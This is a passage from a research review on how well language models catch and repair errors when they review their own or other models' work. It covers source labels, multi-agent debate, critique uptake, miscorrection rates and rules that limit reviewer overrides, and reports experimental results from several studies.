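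Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, attributed the same answers to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Averaged over 40 model versions, ratings of work with no single correct answer were 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the work was labelled as the model's own rather than another model's. The effect of the label nearly disappeared when there was an error to correct. In the matching correction test, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, but the errors were too easy for this test to reveal a difference.

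In a harder test on public reasoning questions, whether a wrong answer was labelled as the model's own or another model's also made no clear difference. Across 18 model versions, final accuracy was 0.11 percentage points higher with the "own" label (95% confidence interval −1.25 to 1.45). Even the clearest difference was small, with accuracy 1.43 points lower under the "own" label than with no stated author (−2.81 to −0.08).

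Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to drafts they really wrote. Four models wrote drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as using only capital letters. The model that wrote each draft then accepted or rejected a correction in the same conversation, and another model judged the same correction in a new conversation. A program had confirmed that every correction worked. Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of corrections to their own drafts and 20.4% of corrections to other models' drafts. The difference of −5.1 points was not significant (−12.9 to 2.7).

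This null result is weak because the comparison models varied in strictness, rejecting between 8.8% and 43.6% of the corrections. It also doesn't contradict the blind spot, since Guey and Bougault showed the author model a specific correction that it only had to accept, whereas Tsui's models had to start checking on their own.

Labels also made little difference to whether reviewers followed a wrong draft. Gong and colleagues presented the same drafts as a teammate's work, as unverified tool output, or with no source. On two sets of questions about texts, the rates at which reviewers abandoned their correct answers did not differ significantly across the three labels. On HotpotQA, the tests ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, but results for Kimi K2.6 and for the other question set were less conclusive. Telling reviewers to prioritize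 the evidence didn't help either.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, audited reviews of 165 machine-learning manuscripts and found that the reputation of human authors had no detectable effect on error detection. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the manuscripts and gave two language models versions that listed no authors, authors at prestigious institutions, or authors at fictitious, obscure ones. Compared with anonymous manuscripts, the odds of detecting an error were 1.09 times as high with prestigious authors (p = 0.19) and 1.04 times as high with obscure ones (p = 0.49). An odds ratio of 1.09 would raise a 12% detection rate to only about 13%. Review scores also hardly changed.

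Instructing the models to cross-check numbers, tables and figures had a much larger effect, raising detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models were writing general reviews, so an error missing from a review doesn't show that the model judged the passage correct. The stated authors were people, so the experiment also doesn't show how the models would respond to the name of another model.

### Anonymous answers in a debate

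The apparent source matters more when a model has to choose between its own answer and another's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of the same model each answer a question, read one peer's answer, and answer again. The standard prompt labeled one answer as the model's own "most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's. The anonymous prompt labeled both "Agent Opinion" and put them in random order.

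When the two answers differed, the researchers measured conformity, the share of cases in which the model switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy, the share in which it kept its own. In their model of the debate,

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T

Here b is the weight the model already gave each answer, w is the weight it adds after seeing who gave that answer, and T is the total weight on all possible answers after this addition. Because the agents are copies of one model, the differences in b should average out over many questions. Removing the labels makes the two values of w equal, so the average gap should then be near zero.

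On medical questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%. Without labels, the shares were 51.2% and 48.8%, so the gap fell from 60.8 percentage points to 2.4. Labels pushed models towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and towards their own answer in the other two, both with Mistral-7B.

Following a peer is harmful only when the peer is wrong. In the same test with Qwen2.5-32B, the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one 64.3% less often when the labels were removed. It also corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right one 14.9% less often. Overall accuracy barely changed across the models and datasets that Choi and colleagues compared. One possible reason is that the final answer was a majority vote of the five agents, so a single changed answer often made no difference.

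In ordinary cross-model refinement, the reviewer sees the generator's solution but not an answer of its own, so anonymity can't help in the same way. When Zhang and Shrestha showed reviewers both solutions under neutral labels, the reviewers still sometimes returned to their own wrong answers. Choi and colleagues also tested agents with different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, and got similar results, but the agents were all copies of one model.

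Labeling text as someone else's made Tsui's models more critical of an error but made Choi and colleagues' models more likely to follow a peer. These results may be compatible, since models learn in training to respond to what others send them, and they can respond by correcting it or by conceding. Tsui's planted errors were often easy to refute, whereas Choi and colleagues' debating models had to choose between two answers they could have produced themselves.

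### Errors that remain under an external label

In cross-model refinement, the reviewer receives the solution as input, so the masking rates in earlier sections already include any benefit of presenting it that way. Tsui suggests that systems of several models may partly avoid the blind spot because one model's output becomes another's input. But a developer can make the same change with a single model by giving it its own solution in a new session, as Song did. To show that using a different model helps, a study has to compare it with this kind of self-review. If the study instead compares it with a model that corrects itself mid-answer, it would wrongly attribute the effect of presenting the solution as input to the second model.

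The revised *Self-Correction Bench* shows that presenting a model's naturally occurring errors as a user's may do little to help the model catch them. Tsui showed three small models errors that each had made and failed to catch, as if they came from a user. On one set of mathematics problems, the models caught 6.1% to 9.9% of these errors. On a second set, which also included factual questions, two of the models caught 4.3% to 10.8%.

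Llama-3.1-8B caught 9.9% of its own errors on the first set, although it had corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in word problems when they came from a user. Harder problems explain only some of this difference, since the rate was still only 12.4% without the two most difficult groups. A planted error may be one the model would never make, while its own errors often reflect something it doesn't know or has misunderstood, and attributing them to someone else doesn't change that.

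## Studies that follow a review through to the final answer

A reviewer that catches an error may still not improve the answer, because in many systems it only writes a critique and the generator revises the solution. In this execute, review and revise pipeline, a wrong solution becomes right only if the reviewer objects, its critique is sound, the generator acts on it, and the revision is correct. The repair share r in the earlier accuracy formula therefore combines how often the generator acts on a critique (uptake) with how often the revision then succeeds.

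Cuadron and Gupta also had ten models review matched pairs of correct and wrong programs, but collected only their verdicts. Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The harm from these false rejections would depend on how the generator responds to them, which the experiment doesn't cover.

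### One generator and three reviewers

Tanveer tracked the final answer after every rejection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. After each rejection, Gemini revised its solution once. A program checked all answers against the answer key.

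| Original answer and outcome | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews | Llama-3.1-8B reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 7 | 21 | 46 |
| Wrong, rejected, repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected, replaced by another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected, returned unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct, accepted | 34 | 51 | 52 |
| Correct, rejected, returned unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
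| Correct, rejected, broken | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct after review** | **58** | **64** | **52** |

Self-review caught 85% of the wrong answers but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. The reviewer from another family, gpt-oss-20b, caught 56% and rejected 2%. Llama caught 4%, changed no answers, and doubled the number of tokens used. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain from self-review (p = 0.146) and the difference between the two reviewers (p = 0.238) were not.

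Self-review masked the fewest errors but left more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did. Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision, the share of its objections that are right, should matter more than how many errors it detects. That is good advice for someone who uses every answer the pipeline returns. Someone who uses only accepted solutions might prefer self-review, since 7 of the 41 solutions it accepted were wrong (17%), compared with 21 of 72 for gpt-oss-20b (29%). Llama accepted 98 solutions, of which 46 were wrong (47%), so its approval was very little evidence that a solution was correct.

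Llama's approvals could still sound convincing. In one review, it restated the steps of a wrong solution, wrote that an area was "correctly calculated as π/4", and endorsed the final answer of 6, although the correct answer was 133.

Technical limits also affected the masking rates. An early run had lost 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews to a limit on its provider's service, so Tanveer gave all three reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. The reviewers couldn't check the missing steps, and Zhou and colleagues had found that strong generators tend to make their mistakes early. The missing steps may also have led Gemini to reject correct solutions because they looked incomplete.

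Even with the shorter input, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and these counted as acceptances. Among the errors it properly reviewed, gpt-oss-20b masked between 16% (5 of 32), if all 16 unreadable reviews were of wrong solutions, and 44% (21 of 48), if all were of correct ones. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar fault in a code-review system, which could record a successful review when the reviewer had received only part of its input. Developers therefore need to separate failed reviews from approvals before attributing masked errors to the reviewing model.

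### Why bad critiques did little harm

When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. It then returned 15 of them unchanged and replaced the other three with wrong answers. In one case, the correct answer was 17, but Gemini argued in its review that the number had to be smaller because of the nine-point circle, a circle through nine special points of a triangle, and changed its answer to 7. If it had replaced all 18 correct answers with wrong ones, self-review would have lowered accuracy to 43%.

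Tanveer calls this reluctance to change an answer "revision inertia" and argues that it made a poor reviewer look safe. But Gemini changed its answer after 32 of the 41 justified rejections and only 3 of the 18 false ones, so it didn't resist all criticism. It may have recognised the bad critiques, or it may have solved each problem again and reached the same answer on those it could already do. In that case, some of the repairs came from the second attempt, not the critique. Tanveer didn't test Gemini on a second attempt without a critique, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

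The quality of the critiques may still have mattered. When Gemini changed an answer, it ended with the right one 26% of the time after its own critiques (35 changed answers) and 50% of the time after gpt-oss-20b's (24 changed answers). The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.096), and Tanveer concludes that the choice of reviewer has a much clearer effect on which answers get rejected than on how well the generator repairs them. But with so few changed answers, the experiment could easily miss a real difference. The two reviewers also rejected different solutions, and gpt-oss-20b may have rejected ones that were easier to repair.

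### Correct critiques that the solver ignores

In a much larger experiment, *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models act on correct critiques. It tested two ways of organising review on 4,181 olympiad problems. In the pipeline, a planner broke down the problem, a solver answered it, and a reviewer sent back critiques. In the group discussion, three models worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, filled every role, so the results reflect how the review was organised rather than differences between models.

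| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Answer changed after a correct critique | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Answer repaired after a correct critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answer kept after a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Correct on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The first row gives the precision of the reviews. Precision leaves out errors that the reviewer didn't object to, so it doesn't show how often reviewers masked errors. The pipeline's reviewer was right more often when it objected, but the solver changed its answer after only a third of the correct critiques. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell this from a masked error, though the review record contains the objection.

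Ignored critiques account for only part of the gap in repairs. Among correct critiques that led to a change, about 15% produced a right answer in the pipeline and 31% in the discussion. If the solver had acted on every correct critique and succeeded at the same 15% rate, the pipeline would still have repaired about half as many errors as the discussion.

Yang and colleagues then tried to get the solver to act on more critiques. When it had to acknowledge each critique in writing, it acted on even fewer of them (17.5%), and accuracy after retries fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. (A grader with the answer key decided when to allow a retry, so an ordinary user couldn't reach these levels by the same method.) Putting the critique directly into the solver's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, even though the solver acted on only 22.7% of correct critiques, still fewer than in the original pipeline.

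A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 supports the same conclusion. On 835 problems, the pipeline changed its answer after 9.2% of correct critiques and the discussion after 74.2%, but the pipeline was more accurate (65.6% versus 58.7%). A solver that ignores most critiques misses chances to fix its mistakes, but it also keeps correct answers when the critique is wrong. Which effect is larger depends on the model and on how often its first answer is right.

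### How often a changed answer is still wrong

Acting on a critique helps only if the new answer is better. Nilayam and colleagues measured two rates in debates between three copies of a model and in self-review, using five models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. The detection rate is the share of answers that a model changes, and the miscorrection rate is the share of those changes that end in a wrong answer.

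Across the 14 combinations of model, question set and method analysed, the miscorrection rate ranged from 53% to 94%. It was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash in debates on graduate-level science questions and highest for the tiny Llama-3.2-1B in debates on grade-school mathematics. The detection rate varied much more proportionally, from 1.3% to 21.0% in debates. On the same hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answers about seven times as often as Gemini, although their initial accuracies were similar.

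Nilayam and colleagues argue that adding models or rounds can't raise expected accuracy while most changes end in wrong answers. But replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same, so accuracy can still rise if more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. In their debates on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They suggest that a majority vote among the three copies of the model explains the early gain.

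Their miscorrection rate also counts correct answers that became wrong. They report that these were under 2% of all changes, but the figures for GPT-4.1's self-review of the science questions don't fit this. GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers, and about a third of the changes ended in a right answer, which should have raised its accuracy by 7.4 points. Accuracy instead fell by 2.0 points, so about 9.4% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong. Answers that the software couldn't read could explain at most about 2 of those 9.4 points. If the rate counted only answers that were wrong before the change, it would be between 40% and 48%, compared with the reported 66%.

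Tanveer's counts separate the two outcomes. Of the wrong answers that Gemini changed, 72% were still wrong after self-review and 50% after gpt-oss-20b's review. Miscorrection is common in both experiments, but Nilayam and colleagues didn't test a reviewer from another family, so the 53% to 94% range may not apply to one.

### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

Models fix far more errors when they receive reliable feedback. *RefineBench* gives every problem a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and a response passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. Models revise either without help or with feedback after each attempt on which criteria they failed. The table shows the share of responses that passed.

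| Model | First response | Fifth response, no feedback | Fifth response, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Much of the difficulty seems to be knowing what to look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the whole checklist without being told which criteria it had failed. Models that received feedback on only half of the criteria met those criteria but made little progress on the rest.

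These results are compatible with the high miscorrection rates, because the feedback and the tasks were different. In self-review, models receive no new information, and in debates they receive other copies' answers, which may be wrong. In *RefineBench*, the feedback comes from the same checklist that determines the score, so it includes every scored fault and no false ones. Many of its tasks are also essays or legal questions, where a model can often meet a criterion by adding a missing point. A competition problem requires one exact answer, and knowing that a step is wrong may not be enough to find that answer. Some checklist items may also reveal part of the answer, since models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. The results are best read as showing what a generator can do with a nearly perfect reviewer.

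In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models similarly informed feedback but withheld the final answer. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and explained what had gone wrong. A filter then removed the final answer from the explanation. The solver could try up to ten times. On 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

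Even so, every model stayed below the accuracy it would have reached by following all the sound feedback. The best models finished 15% to 25% below this ceiling on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on graduate-level science questions. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify Claude 3.7's remaining errors on four question sets. That model attributed 63% to 100% of the errors to Claude not following clear and accurate feedback, depending on the question set and whether Claude used extended thinking. The 100% figures for AIME cover few cases, since the set has only 30 problems.

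The solvers often returned to the same wrong answers. When Jiang and colleagues drew 25 new answers in each round and discarded any that had already failed, accuracy improved but didn't reach the ceiling. They found no sign that greater confidence in an answer or greater familiarity with the subject made the models resist feedback.

An ordinary reviewer can also give wrong feedback, which may be worse than none. When Li asked older models to guess where their own mistake was and use that guess as a hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. In a real pipeline, the reviewer may have misunderstood the problem, so repair rates will probably be closer to Tanveer's than to those in *RefineBench*.

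### Errors that pass through several stages

In longer pipelines, each model rewrites what the previous one produced, and the reviewer may never see the error in its original form. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in data that a model had extracted from company filings. A second model made calculations from the data, a third turned the results into a report, and a fourth reviewed the report for consistency. In one example, the planted error changes Boeing's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second model calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the third attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the explanation. The reviewer has no access to the filings, so it can't compare the figure with the original.

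GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, looked for suspicious claims after each stage, also without access to the filings. It detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the extracted information, 60.4% after the calculations, 53.2% in the written report, and 50.9% after the final review. Detection fell most after the calculations, because checking a derived percentage requires working back to the original number.

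However, part of the fall may be due to later models leaving some figures out, because Singh and Pawar divided by all 346 errors at every stage. In a separate run with Gemini and no checks, only 65.9% of the planted figures were still in the text after the writing stage. The judge can't find an error that is no longer there, and such an error does the reader no harm. A calculation meant to show that errors become harder to detect should include only those still present. The study also doesn't report how often the judge flagged correct figures.

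Singh and Pawar then had a program compare the text with known correct figures. When it checked the text after each of the first three stages, 16.2% of the planted errors survived to the end. With a single check after the last stage, 58.4% survived, and with no check, 60.7% did. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the final check could only flag errors, because no model came after it to correct them, so the comparison mostly shows the value of correcting errors instead of just finding them. Also, few developers would have a list of correct figures to check against.

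The next model also didn't always use the corrections from the early checks. For 87 of the 266 errors that those checks caught (33%), it removed the wrong figure but didn't put in the correct one, despite an instruction to use it. The report no longer contained the error, but it lacked information that the reader might need.

### Limiting when a reviewer may overrule

If reviewers often break correct answers, a developer can restrict which of their changes take effect. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested such a rule on tasks with seven options, where the model had to choose the best option that satisfied a binding constraint, such as a budget limit. Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the model's proposal. Under the evidence gate, it did so only if the reviewer gave figures showing that the proposal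 broke the constraint and the replacement satisfied it, and a program confirmed those figures.

The models were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The table shows how the gate changed the share of cases that ended with the best permitted option, in percentage points compared with broad override.

| Task | Reviewer | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke the constraint | Proposal was permitted but not best |
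|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a policy | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Choosing a policy | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Choosing projects | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Choosing projects | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With broad override on the policy tasks, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate prevented this and kept nearly all the repairs of broken constraints, but it also left every permitted proposal in place, including those the reviewer could have improved. On the project tasks, Mistral found the best option in 87.5% of these cases with broad override. The gate therefore masks, by design, errors in which a proposal is permitted but not the best option, even when the reviewer has noticed them.

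Which rule is better depends on how often the proposals are already correct. Suppose that all proposals on the project tasks satisfy the constraint and a share p of them are correct. With Qwen as the reviewer, the gate gives better results when

59.4p > 51.0(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 46%. For Mistral, the threshold is 68%. Ali also tested the rules on policy proposals that the models had written themselves. The gate raised the share of best choices by 6.3 points for Qwen and lowered it by 2.1 points for Mistral, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

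Changing the instructions was less reliable than using the gate. Ali gave the reviewer an explicit choice between keeping the proposal, replacing it and escalating the decision. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, even though it could have kept them.

In the test on the models' own proposals, each model reviewed its own work, so the results may differ when the reviewer is another model. The gate also works only where a program can check the reviewer's evidence, and a program that can confirm a broken budget limit can usually find one without a reviewer. In these tasks, the reviewer helped mainly by suggesting a replacement. The gate doesn't need labelled questions, which Zhang and Shrestha used to train a selector to choose between solo answers. However, it has no obvious equivalent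 for a mathematical proof or an essay, where the reviewer's objection may be as hard to check as the solution.
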